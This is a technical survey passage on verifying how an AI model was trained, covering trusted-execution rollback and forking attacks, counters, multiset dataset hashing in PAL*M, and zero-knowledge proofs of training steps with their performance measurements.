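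Suppose the program saves a checkpoint after counting 100 medical items. The Trainer lets the run continue to the limit of 500, stops it, restores the old checkpoint and restarts. The program reads a count of 100 and accepts 400 more items. If the program stores the weights and the count separately, the Trainer can combine the latest weights with the old count and end up with a model trained on 900 medical items. If a single tag covers both, the Trainer has to restore the old weights along with the old count, so the finished model has seen at most 500. The Trainer can still produce many versions this way and keep the best.

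In a rollback attack, the Trainer restores an enclave to an earlier state. In a forking attack, it starts several copies of an enclave from the same state, and each copy behaves as if it were the only one. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) explains why both attacks can harm privacy even when every copy follows the rules. Differential privacy protects individuals by adding random noise to results, but an operator that can repeat an analysis with fresh noise can average the noise away. Reusing the same noise does not help if the operator also controls the inputs, because it can run the analysis with and without one person's data and subtract one result from the other to cancel the noise. The paper's system therefore limits how many times a computation may use the data. It keeps the record of past uses with the private key, so wiping the record also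 destroys the key.

The usual remedy for rollback is a monotonic counter, which can only go up. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*. The program hashes its entire state into one digest, attaches the counter's current value and signs the result. After a restart, it checks the signature and compares the stored value with the counter. If the checkpoint's value is 7 and the counter is at 12, the program rejects the checkpoint.

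Early versions of SGX had hardware counters, but TDX and AMD's SEV do not. The SGX counters were also slow. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) measured only 13 increments per second, and *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) notes that such counters can wear out within days. The 2020 paper's system, PALÆMON, avoids most increments by using the hardware counter only to protect itself. Applications send PALÆMON a new hash of their files whenever they save, and it keeps the latest one.

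Counters can also cause false alarms. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) points out that if a server crashes after raising the counter but before saving the new value, the program cannot distinguish the crash from a rollback. A hardware counter normally belongs to one machine, so moving a run to a replacement machine requires help from a trusted party. This is a serious drawback in a large cluster, where machines fail regularly.

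CVM-Store, a storage system for AMD's protected virtual machines, uses an external counter service instead. To save time, it groups writes and updates the counter once per group, at intervals users can set from 1 to 281 milliseconds. After a crash, the host can return the system only to the last group the service confirmed, so at most one group of writes is lost, or two in a faster mode. To prevent forking, the service rejects cloned virtual machines, and each machine must attest again after every boot before it receives its keys. For large files, Sommer and colleagues measured writing speeds within about 1% of the disk's maximum and reading speeds 1% to 19% below it. Their design assumes the counter service is trustworthy, so the Trainer should not run it.

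Google's key service tracks the state of each run across a cluster of enclaves. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that trains for 1,000 rounds, saves its state after each round and releases a model every ten. If it fails during round 206, a new enclave may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, because the program has released no model since round 200. It may not resume from an earlier state, because the program would then release the round-200 model again, possibly with different noise. The service enforces this by updating the run's state in the same indivisible operation that releases a result.

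A Trainer may have a good reason to return to an earlier checkpoint, such as unstable training, but a strict counter would prevent this. Rebound, a system built by Burke and colleagues, allows rollbacks authorised under a policy and records each one in a tamper-evident log. It includes the history in the state that it signs, because the Trainer could otherwise replace a list of permitted checkpoints on its disk with an older list that still had a valid signature. In tests on software releases, Rebound added less than a second to simple builds and under 5% to complex ones. Checkpoints of large models are much bigger, so these figures may not apply to training.

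### Why hashing the dataset once is not enough

A program normally reads a checkpoint all at once, but it may read training data for days, in random order, from a disk that the Trainer controls. Suppose it hashes the whole dataset at the start, gets the expected value and begins training. The Trainer can then replace record 7 before the program reads it again for training. The quote will contain the hash of the original dataset, even though the model was trained on a different record 7.

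Loading the entire dataset into protected memory solves this problem. Laminator, the earlier SGX system from Duddu and colleagues, did this and hashed each file as it was copied into the enclave. It could attest to the make-up of a dataset, a training run, a model's accuracy or a single prediction. The group tested it on six small models, with at most 14.7 million weights, and datasets of 2 to 100 megabytes. Hashing and attestation added at most 0.32% to training time. But everything ran on a CPU, and training a text model with only 2 million weights on 37,500 film reviews took about 59 hours.

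Language models can need far more training data than fits in memory. The Pile, a well-known training set, is over 800 gigabytes. Training software therefore often uses memory mapping, which leaves the dataset on disk and reads each record only when the program asks for it. In January 2026, Chantasantitam and colleagues introduced a way to do this safely in PAL\*M. The program hashes each record as it reads it, so the Trainer cannot change the record between hashing and use.

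An ordinary running hash would depend on the order of the records, so every shuffle would give a different result. PAL\*M instead uses a multiset hash, which ignores order. It converts each item into a number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a large prime $q$:

$$\text{MSH}(M) = \prod_{b} h(b)^{M_b} \bmod q$$

Here $M$ is the collection of items the program has read, $h(b)$ is the number for item $b$, and $M_b$ is how many times the program read that item. Suppose three items have the numbers 3, 5 and 7, and $q$ is 11. Multiplying 3 by 5 gives 15, which leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 11. Multiplying 4 by 7 gives 28, which leaves 6. The result is the same in any order. For example, 7 times 3 is 21, which leaves 10, and 10 times 5 is 50, which leaves 6.

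If the Trainer replaces the second item with one whose number is 4, the result is 84, which leaves a remainder of 7 and exposes the change. With such a small prime, the Trainer could easily find replacements that still give 6, such as items numbered 3, 1 and 2. PAL\*M uses a 2048-bit prime. Its security depends on the standard cryptographic assumption that the discrete logarithm problem is hard to solve.

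Each item in the product is a record together with its index (its position in the dataset). If PAL\*M hashed only the records, the Trainer could return record 5 when the program requested record 2, and vice versa. Each record would still appear once, so the product would be the same. With the index included, "record 5 at position 2" hashes to a different number from "record 5 at position 5", so the swap shows up in the final hash. Swaps matter because the order of training examples can affect a model's behaviour, including its fairness.

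The hash does not show the order in which the program requested the records. Two honest runs that shuffle the records differently will produce the same hash but usually different weights. To fix the order, the approved program has to derive it from a seed in the declared settings.

The method also requires the program to read every record exactly once, so it would not work for a sampler that draws 10,000 items from a larger pool, as in the hospital's case. For partial reads, Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest a Merkle tree, which takes more hashes per record as the dataset grows.

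### PAL\*M's tests on TDX and an H100

The researchers ran PAL\*M in a TDX virtual machine with one H100. They trained GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million weights, on BookCorpus, which contains text from unpublished novels. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini with LoRA on about 52,000 instruction-response pairs. Other tasks included preparing data, computing dataset statistics, testing models, answering prompts, and quantization, which stores weights at lower precision.

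The table gives results for memory-mapped data, except for quantization and the chat session, which used no training dataset. The baseline is the same task on a TDX machine without PAL\*M, so the figures exclude the overhead of TDX itself.

| Task | Baseline | With PAL\*M | Overhead as share of total time | Increase over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics on BookCorpus | 331.7 min | 577.0 min | 42.5% | 74% |
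| Preprocessing 1/100 of BookCorpus | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 37.6% | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% | 1% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 773.8 s | 812.9 s | 4.8% | 5% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% | 13% |
| 50-prompt chat with Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 11.4% | 13% |

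Chantasantitam and colleagues summarise the overhead as under 11% for common operations, although the exam and the chat session slightly exceed that. They calculate overhead as a share of the total time, which gives a smaller figure than the increase over the baseline. The difference is large for the two dataset tasks, where overheads of 38% and 43% mean the work took 60% and 74% longer.

Hashing a record takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds whatever the task, so the relative overhead depends on how long the rest of the work takes. It is small for fine-tuning, which needs roughly 200 to 380 milliseconds per record, and large for computing statistics, which needs only a few. Trainers can spread out this overhead because they need to attest to a dataset's statistics only once. A hash based on elliptic curves cut the measurement overhead by 47% in one test, but its running time depended on the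 data. The group therefore recommends that version only for public datasets, which would rule it out for the hospital's records.

All the datasets in these tests were small enough to fit in the virtual machine's memory. PAL\*M added only 0.014% overhead when BookCorpus was loaded into memory before training GPT-2. Memory mapping is therefore worth its overhead mainly for datasets too large to load.

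The group formally checked four cases in Tamarin, with data in memory or on disk and with public or private outputs. The check confirmed that the secret keys stayed secret and that the Verifier would accept a quote only if the measured image had been installed and the output came from the stated operation and inputs.

The check is weaker for data on disk. For this data, the model assumes that two runs with the same multiset read the records in the same order. The group justified this assumption by hand, but their proof shows only that if the final hash matches, every record was the right one for its index. It does not establish the order. The model also reads records in index order, so the Tamarin analysis does not cover random sampling, which is why the group chose the multiset hash.

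### Recording what was used and refusing what is forbidden

PAL\*M mainly records what a run used. A quote for training covers hashes of the settings, the model's architecture, the dataset and the finished weights. If the manifest requires a learning rate of 0.1 and the Trainer enters 0.01, the program trains with 0.01 and the quote contains the hash of those settings. The Verifier can see that the hash is wrong and reject the run, but only after training ends. The multiset hash likewise exposes a substituted record only after the program has read the whole dataset.

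These records can still help check the hospital's cap. The Trainer could select the 10,000 items for an epoch and store them as a separate dataset. PAL\*M could attest that at most 5% of the items were tagged as medical, then attest that the program trained on a dataset with the same hash. An auditor who received both quotes would know that the declared run kept to the cap. But PAL\*M would not prevent a run with 8% medical items, and the Trainer could keep the resulting weights.

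The approved program can refuse such a run only if it has the expected hash of the settings before it starts and checks each record before using it. A Merkle tree lets it check records individually. This can probably be as fast as PAL\*M's check, because an ordinary hash takes microseconds and a Merkle path needs only a few. The hospital can also make the key available only to a program that performs these checks. All of this can run on the hardware PAL\*M already uses.

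### What enforcement cannot reach

Key release protects only data that the Trainer has never held in readable form. The company can train anywhere, without the hospital's key, on its own medical texts or on records it received unencrypted for an earlier project. The enclave can keep such data out of the declared run only if the manifest excludes it and its tags are correct.

False tags and licences are harder to catch. In CalTrain, a valid tag showed that a record came from someone with the right key, but not that its contents were accurate. Duddu and colleagues limit attestation to facts that a program can compute, and rely on certificates from outside organisations for the origin of data or its suitability for a purpose. The approved program could search for medical text itself, which would catch crude mislabelling, but it could not check whether the company had permission to use a text.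 It could also reject exact copies of a record, though a Trainer could evade this check by changing a few words.

The Trainer can also run other training jobs outside the enclave. Before the declared run, it could train the base model on undeclared medical data. The manifest can fix the hash of that model, but the hospital cannot tell from the hash how the Trainer made it. After the run, the Trainer could continue training the released weights on an ordinary GPU. The hospital would notice if it received the altered model, because the hash would not match the one in the quote, but not if the Trainer used that model only in its own products.

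The hospital could require the enclave to encrypt the weights before releasing them and use a key service that gives the key only to approved programs. This would prevent the company from training the weights further elsewhere, but would not affect a separate model the company trained entirely on other machines.

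## How a proof certifies the arithmetic of a training step

With a proof of training, an auditor does not have to trust the chip for every multiplication, as they would with an enclave. The Trainer runs the step as usual, keeps the numbers it produced, commits to them, and proves that they satisfy the equations of the declared procedure. How the Trainer got the numbers does not matter, so a Trainer that guessed the right gradients would also pass.

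A step has four stages:

1. **Forward pass.** The model turns the batch into predictions, one layer at a time. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, with a few non-linear functions in between.
2. **Loss.** The program compares the predictions with the correct answers.
3. **Backward pass.** Starting from the last layer, the program works out how each weight affected the loss.
4. **Update.** The optimizer changes the weights.

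*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), since renamed VeriLoRA, presents a prover for LoRA fine-tuning of language models with up to 13 billion weights. Like most provers for large models, the prover uses the sumcheck protocol for matrix operations and lookup tables for most other functions.

Both methods use whole numbers modulo a prime. Modulo 101, for instance, numbers wrap around after 100, so 106 equals 5 and −1 equals 100. Real provers use much larger primes, so the values in an honest computation never wrap around. The Trainer multiplies every weight and activation (a value passed between layers) by a fixed scale and rounds it to a whole number, so the proved arithmetic differs slightly from ordinary training.

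### Checking a matrix product at one random point

Each entry of a matrix product $C = AB$ is a sum:

$$C[i,j] = \sum_k A[i,k]\,B[k,j]$$

For two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, recomputing the product takes about 69 billion multiplications. The Verifier can avoid this by checking a single random blend of all the entries. To define the blend, each matrix becomes a function of coordinates, its multilinear extension. For a two-by-two matrix $M$, this is

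$$\tilde M(u,v) = (1-u)(1-v)M_{00} + (1-u)v\,M_{01} + u(1-v)M_{10} + uv\,M_{11}$$

The formula gives the entries themselves when $u$ and $v$ are 0 or 1, and combines all four at any other point. If $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$, then $\tilde C(u,v)$ equals $\tilde A(u,0)\tilde B(0,v) + \tilde A(u,1)\tilde B(1,v)$ at every point.

Take these matrices, modulo 101:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

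The Trainer commits to all three, and the Verifier then picks a random point, say (2, 3). The left side is $\tilde C(2,3) = 2\cdot19 - 3\cdot22 - 4\cdot43 + 6\cdot50 = 100$. For the right side, setting $u = 2$ combines the rows of $A$ into (5, 6), and setting $v = 3$ combines the columns of $B$ into (8, 10). This gives $5\cdot8 + 6\cdot10 = 100$, which matches the left side.

That sum has only two terms, but for the larger matrices it would have 4,096. The sumcheck protocol shortens it. The Trainer replaces the index 0 or 1 with a variable $X$ and sends the polynomial

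$$g(X) = (5+X)(8+2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X^2$$

The Verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$, then picks another random number, say 4. Since $g(4) = 144$, which is 43 modulo 101, the claim about a sum is reduced to a claim about one product, $\tilde A(2,4)\cdot\tilde B(4,3) = 43$. The commitments must let the Trainer open each matrix at one point, which means proving the value of its extension there without revealing the rest. The openings give 9 and 16, whose product is 144, or 43 modulo 101.

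Suppose the Trainer changes the last entry of $C$ from 50 to 51. The left side at (2, 3) becomes 106, which is 5 modulo 101, instead of 100. To hide this, the Trainer needs a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as $43 + 18X + 2X^2$. At $X = 4$ this gives 46, but the opened values still give 43, so the Verifier rejects the proof. A false quadratic can match the true one at no more than two of the 101 possible values of $X$, so it passes this check at most about 2% of the time. The wrong entry would also go undetected if the Verifier picked 0 for $u$ or $v$, which has about a 2% chance. These odds are too high for practical use, but VeriLoRA makes them negligible by using a field of about $2^{254}$ numbers.

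The Trainer must commit before it learns the random point. If it knew the point was (2, 3), it could get a false matrix accepted by raising the last entry by 1, which adds 6 to the left side, and lowering the first entry by 3, which subtracts 6. In non-interactive proofs, the Trainer derives each "random" number by hashing all the earlier commitments and messages, so changing a matrix also changes the point.

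For the larger matrices, each index has 12 binary digits, so the protocol takes 12 rounds instead of one, and each round halves the number of terms. The plain protocol leaks a little information, such as the blended values, so zero-knowledge versions hide the messages too.

A proof can also chain sumchecks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a claim about a model's last layer at one random point. A sumcheck turns it into a claim about that layer's weights and a claim about its input. The input is the previous layer's output, so the second claim becomes the starting point for the next sumcheck. The Verifier checks that this claim carries over unchanged at each layer, down to the input text.

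Matrix products are the easier part of the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that the Trainer's work in the sumcheck grows only with the size of the matrices, whereas ordinary multiplication takes thousands of operations per entry.

### Looking up softmax and activation functions

Some functions used in training are awkward to express as additions and multiplications. Softmax, which turns a row of scores into probabilities, needs exponentials. Activation functions, which let a network represent more than straight-line relationships, have curves or kinks. For these functions, the Trainer can instead use a lookup argument, which proves that each input-output pair it used appears in a public table of every permitted input and its correct output.

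ReLU, a simple activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. A tiny table for it has the rows (−1, 0), (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The Verifier picks a random number, say 10, and each pair $(x, y)$ becomes the single number $x + 10y$. The table is now −1, 0, 11 and 22. If a step used ReLU on 1, 2 and 1, the Trainer's private list is 11, 22 and 11. The Trainer also commits to how often it used each row, here 0, 0, 2 and 1 times. The Verifier picks a second random number $\delta$, and a sumcheck proves that

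$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\delta + s_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\delta + t_j}$$

Here $s_i$ are the Trainer's values, $t_j$ the table's rows and $m_j$ the counts. With the honest list, both sides contain $1/(\delta+11)$ twice and $1/(\delta+22)$ once. If the Trainer claimed that ReLU turns 1 into 2, the left side would contain $1/(\delta+21)$. No table row produces that term, so the two sides would differ for all but a few values of $\delta$.

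VeriLoRA's lookup tables have only 65,536 rows each, far too few to cover the range of inputs to softmax. Liao and colleagues therefore split each input into five digits and look up each digit in its own table. This works because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. For example, the Trainer can find $e^{-3.45}$ by multiplying $e^{-3}$, $e^{-0.4}$ and $e^{-0.05}$, which takes three tables of ten rows each instead of one table of a thousand rows.

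Softmax also divides each exponential by the sum of its row. VeriLoRA replaces this division with an offset, which the Trainer subtracts from every score in the row so that the exponentials add up to 1. Because the Trainer supplies the offset, the circuit has to check that the row adds up to 1, allowing for rounding. Otherwise, the Trainer could scale the whole row up or down. The three conditions that Liao and colleagues list for softmax cover the digits, the exponentials and their product, but not the sum, so a Verifier who reviews the circuit should confirm that it checks the sum too.

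### The backward pass

The backward pass starts from the predictions. For the usual loss in language modelling, the gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the correct value, which is 1 for the right word and 0 for every other word. Computing the update requires this subtraction but not the value of the loss, so the Trainer needs to prove the loss only if it wants to report it.

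Going back through a matrix product takes two more matrix products. If a layer computed $Y = XW$ and $G_Y$ is the gradient for its output, then

$$G_X = G_Y W^\top, \qquad G_W = X^\top G_Y$$

where $\top$ means that rows and columns change places. $G_X$ goes back to the previous layer, and $G_W$ is used to update the weights. Sumcheck handles both in the same way as the forward product. Transposing a matrix only swaps the coordinates of its extension. The example matrix $A$ has the value 8 at (2, 3), and its transpose has the value 8 at (3, 2). A prover can therefore use the commitment from the forward pass, which also prevents the Trainer from using one set of weights to make predictions and another to compute gradients. VeriLoRA instead proves transposition with a lookup.

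The backward pass needs the derivatives of activation functions, which VeriLoRA looks up in separate tables. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) use a neater method for ReLU in *zkDL*. The Trainer commits to the binary digits of every input, including a sign bit $b$ that is 1 for negative numbers. The forward output is $(1-b)$ times the input, and the outgoing gradient in the backward pass is $(1-b)$ times the incoming gradient. The same bit controls both passes, so the Trainer cannot treat a value as positive in one and negative in the other. The Trainer also proves that each digit $d$ is 0 or 1 by showing that $d(d-1) = 0$.

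LoRA adds the product of two narrow matrices to a frozen weight matrix, $W' = W + PQ$. The gradients of the two matrices are $G_P = G_{W'}Q^\top$ and $G_Q = P^\top G_{W'}$. VeriLoRA adds such a pair to one matrix in each layer. This leaves few weights to update, but the forward pass still runs through every frozen layer, and the backward pass through nearly all of them. LoRA therefore reduces the work of proving the update much more than the work of proving the two passes.

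The circuit must also contain the right formulas for the declared model. In a Transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer adds its result to its input through a residual connection. Liao and colleagues include this addition in their forward equations, but their printed formula for passing the gradient back through the second half of a layer has no term for it. This may be shorthand, but if the circuit follows the printed formula, a valid proof would certify something other than the gradient of the declared loss.

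### The optimizer's update

VeriLoRA proves the simplest update, which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate. AdamW, which Akgül and colleagues build into their circuits, also keeps its two running averages:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon} + \lambda\theta_t\right)$$

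The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how quickly old gradients lose influence, $\lambda$ sets the weight decay, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. AdamW corrects this by dividing them by $1-\beta_1^t$ and $1-\beta_2^t$, which gives $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$. These corrections depend on the step number $t$, so the Verifier must know $t$.

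For a weight of 0.500, a gradient of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.1, the simple optimizer gives a new weight of 0.480. On its first step without weight decay, AdamW has $\hat m = 0.20$ and $\sqrt{\hat v} = 0.20$. Their ratio is 1, so the new weight is 0.400. If the Trainer could make up the second average and set $\hat v$ to 4, the ratio would drop to 0.1 and the new weight would be 0.490. The commitments must therefore cover both averages at every step.

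The averages need only multiplication and addition, but the update also needs a square root and a division. The Trainer can supply the answers and prove that they are right. To show that the square root of 50, rounded down, is 7, it proves that 50 is at least $7^2 = 49$ and less than $8^2 = 64$. To show that 30 divided by 7 is 4 with remainder 2, it proves that $30 = 7\cdot4 + 2$ and that the remainder is between 0 and 6.

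This is still not enough modulo 101, because $7\cdot62 = 434$ wraps around to 30. A Trainer could therefore claim that 30 divided by 7 is 62 with no remainder, so the circuit also has to limit the size of the answer. *ZKBoost*, the prover for decision trees, adds range checks to its comparisons, divisions and rounding for this reason. Its designers warn that a dishonest prover can cause such overflows on purpose, and that the weakness affects machine-learning proofs in general.

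Leaving AdamW out of the proof makes little difference to the speed of a LoRA prover, because AdamW would update only about 2 million numbers in a 7-billion-weight model with rank-8 LoRA pairs on one matrix per layer. If training updated every weight, proving AdamW would require a circuit with billions of square roots and divisions per step.

### From one step to a whole run

The proof for step 7 must start from the weights and averages that step 6 produced. The Trainer commits to them after each step, and the Verifier checks that the commitment at the end of one proof matches the one at the start of the next. The first commitment must match the declared starting model, with both averages at zero, and the last must match the released weights. Each proof must also show that the Trainer drew the batch from the committed dataset by the declared method.

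With these commitments, the Trainer can prove steps in any order. Training step 7 has to wait for step 6, but once both are finished and committed, separate machines can prove them at the same time. Sun and colleagues also stack matrices of the same shape from different layers and steps into one block and run a single sumcheck over it. Stacking $N$ products adds only about $\log N$ extra rounds, whereas separate proofs would need $N$ times as much space. However, the Trainer has to keep the intermediate values of every step in the stack.

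VeriLoRA produces a separate set of proofs for each step. For a 7-billion-weight model, Liao and colleagues report 183 megabytes of commitments per step, or about 183 gigabytes after 1,000 steps. Recursion avoids this accumulation. The proof for step 7, for example, establishes both that the weights changed correctly in step 7 and that the Trainer holds a valid proof for steps 1 to 6. The Verifier then needs only the last proof, however long the run was. But the Trainer has more to compute, because the circuit for each step must also check an earlier proof.

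Folding reduces that extra work by merging two claims before proving either. Suppose the claims are $2\cdot3 = 6$ and $4\cdot5 = 20$. The Trainer commits to all six numbers and to the cross term, $2\cdot5 + 4\cdot3 = 22$. The Verifier picks a random number, say 10. The merged factors are $2 + 10\cdot4 = 42$ and $3 + 10\cdot5 = 53$, and the merged result is $6 + 10\cdot22 + 100\cdot20 = 2{,}226$, which equals $42\cdot53$. If the second claim had been $4\cdot5 = 21$, the merged result would have been 2,326 and the check would have failed. The Trainer can fold in one step after another and prove only the final merged claim. Akgül and colleagues combine their step proofs into one proof per epoch, then combine those into a certificate for the whole run.

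### Provers from logistic regression to language models

Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023) defined zero-knowledge proofs of training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* and built one for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. Part of their method is "MPC-in-the-head", in which the prover simulates several parties that carry out the computation together, then reveals the records of some of them for checking. Their prover can process the data as a stream, so its memory use does not grow with the length of the computation.

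*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, which added recursion for neural networks. Kaizen proves each step with sumchecks and merges the proof into the previous one, so the Trainer does not have to decide in advance how long to train. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to verify, regardless of the number of steps or the size of the dataset.

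| Prover | Training it covered | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each | Under 10 minutes, after about an hour of preparation |
| zkDL | One update of an 8-layer network with 10 million weights, on 64 images | Under 1 second |
| Kaizen | One update of VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, on 16 images | About 15 minutes |
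| VeriLoRA | One LoRA update of a language model with 3 to 13 billion weights, on one text | 122 to 249 seconds, plus 156 to 554 seconds for commitments |

The gap in proving time between zkDL and Kaizen is smaller than it looks, because Kaizen's time includes the recursion that keeps its final proof small, VGG-11 uses each weight many times per image, and zkDL runs on graphics processors. Abbaszadeh and colleagues measured Kaizen as 24 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs, but at 15 minutes per step, a run of 10,000 steps would still take 104 days to prove on one machine.

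VeriLoRA ran on a server with one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The often-quoted proving time of two to four minutes per step excludes the commitments, which Liao and colleagues describe as covering intermediate values that change at every step. If that is right, each step needs new commitments and takes between about 4.6 and 13.4 minutes in total. In the hospital's case, an epoch of 10,000 items, with one item per step, would need two to four weeks of proving on one GPU and another 18 to 64 days for the commitments. The Trainer could divide the steps among 100 GPUs and finish in about a day.

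Newer work has mostly avoided proving every step. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the total effort grows in proportion to the number of steps. ZKBoost checks finished decision trees from the bottom up instead of proving how the program built them, which lets it check many trees in parallel. Liang and colleagues judge that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical with current techniques, and they prove how the finished model performs instead. VeriDP, a recent prover for training with differential privacy, does cover individual steps. Xia and colleagues list it at 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on a single processor core, for models with up to 11.2 million weights.

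Provers for the forward pass alone have improved much faster. zkLLM, an earlier system, took 803 seconds to prove a pass of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) through a 13-billion-weight model, or about 2.6 tokens per second. The newest system in Xia and colleagues' list, from the company Attestable, proves 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4 on one Nvidia H100. That is about 20 times faster, on a model more than twice the size. Provers for training could adopt some of the same methods, such as smaller primes and 8-bit whole numbers, but training also needs gradients, whose values vary over a wider range.

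### Where the time and memory go

In November 2026, Xia and colleagues published their own measurements of VeriLoRA on an 80-gigabyte A100. One of the colleagues, Taotao Wang, also co-wrote the VeriLoRA paper.

| Model and input | Proving | Verifying | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, 64 tokens | 38.0 s | 11.6 s | 13.6 GB |
| 7 billion weights, 512 tokens | 76.1 s | 17.7 s | 18.5 GB |
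| 7 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 39.7 s | 39.9 GB |
| 13 billion weights, 64 tokens | 44.7 s | 12.8 s | 20.6 GB |
| 13 billion weights, 512 tokens | 94.8 s | 20.2 s | 27.2 GB |
| 13 billion weights, 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 46.9 s | 56.2 GB |

With short inputs, opening the commitments takes the largest share of proving time, 46.7% for the smaller model at 64 tokens. Most of that goes to opening the frozen weights, which takes about 11.5 seconds regardless of text length. The openings for intermediate values grow from 6.2 seconds at 64 tokens to 54.6 seconds at 2,048, but the rest of the work grows faster, so the share for all openings falls to 26.1%. Lookups take 27% to 39% of the time across these lengths. The share spent computing the private inputs in modular arithmetic rises from 3.6% to 16.0%, partly because attention, the part of a Transformer that compares tokens with one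 another, produces a value for every pair of tokens.

Given these shares, reducing the number of openings would help much more than a faster sumcheck alone. The frozen weights are the same at every step, so a Trainer could merge many of their openings into a few larger ones.

Verification takes 39.7 seconds per step here, longer than the 1.9 to 3.7 seconds that Liao and colleagues reported. At that rate, an auditor would need 11 hours to check 1,000 steps one by one. A long run therefore needs recursion or folding to reduce the auditor's work, even though this adds to the Trainer's.

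The total times are less certain than the shares. Liao and colleagues' results imply that proving takes about a thousand times as long as the plain training step, whereas Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 times for the smaller model. The runs behind the second range probably covered only part of the model, perhaps one layer. If 253 seconds is 11,100 times the plain step, the plain step took 23 milliseconds. But a forward pass of 2,048 tokens through 7 billion weights needs about 29 trillion operations, which would take an A100 at least 90 milliseconds at its top speed. The same paper reports that zkLLM takes 47.8 seconds for a single layer of a model this size, which comes to about 25 minutes for all 32 layers, and zkLLM proves only the forward pass. VeriLoRA uses similar methods, so it could hardly prove both passes in a sixth of that time. If the runs did cover only one layer,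 proving a full step at 2,048 tokens would take more than two hours on one GPU.

A GPU can have too little memory to produce a proof. The 13-billion-weight run at 2,048 tokens did not fit on a 40-gigabyte card, although moving data took at most 8% of the time in any run where the group measured it. Liao and colleagues report that one LoRA step of a 7-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, about 200 times the size of the model. VeriLoRA keeps peak use below 80 gigabytes by processing one part of a layer at a time and then reusing the memory.

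The total is large for two main reasons. A 16-bit weight becomes a number of about 256 bits. The proof also needs values that ordinary training would discard or never produce, including every activation, gradient, digit, remainder and lookup count.

*Sable* (2026), a prover for the forward pass of language models, shows how far a Trainer can reduce peak memory by repeating work. Its private inputs for a text of 16,384 tokens amount to several terabytes, but it stores only the values that pass between layers and rebuilds those inside each layer when needed, three times per layer. This keeps peak GPU memory to about 77 gigabytes (72 GiB). A training prover could do the same, but it would also have to rebuild the gradients.

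Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM that should have made it faster, including keeping intermediate values on the GPU instead of writing them to disk. Some saved a second or two, but others added as much, and the total time only fell from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. They also found that the version of the code they used did not tie the weight values to the proved claim, so the proof still passed when they altered only the weights. The mathematics of sumcheck does not protect against this kind of mistake, so an auditor has to test the prover's code as well as review the circuit.

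The largest saving may come from changing the training itself. The Trainer computes each step in floating-point arithmetic, then converts the numbers and computes it again in modular arithmetic for the proof. If the model trained in whole numbers that the prover could use directly, the first computation would supply most of the private inputs. Xia and colleagues cite small language models that give nearly the same output with 12-bit whole numbers, but it is still unclear whether training in such formats would be accurate enough.

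## The difference between the arithmetic proved and the arithmetic run

If a Trainer computes a step in floating-point arithmetic and then repeats it in modular arithmetic, the proof covers only the modular computation. All the provers that Xia and colleagues measured convert the model to whole or fixed-point numbers before proving. The two computations usually give slightly different weights, so the Verifier needs to know how much they can differ and which weights the Trainer delivers.

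### Why a GPU can give two answers to one sum

A floating-point number has a sign, a limited number of significant binary digits, and an exponent that places the binary point. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps 24 significant digits, while BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, keeps eight. After each operation, the processor rounds the exact result to the nearest number in the format. If two are equally near, it chooses by default the one whose last binary digit is 0, according to *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025).

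From $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, up to twice that number, FP32 can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives 16,777,217, which is halfway between two of them, and the processor rounds it back down to $2^{24}$. The order of the operations therefore changes the answer:

$$(1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad 1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24}) = 1$$

A finite field never rounds, so both orders give 1.

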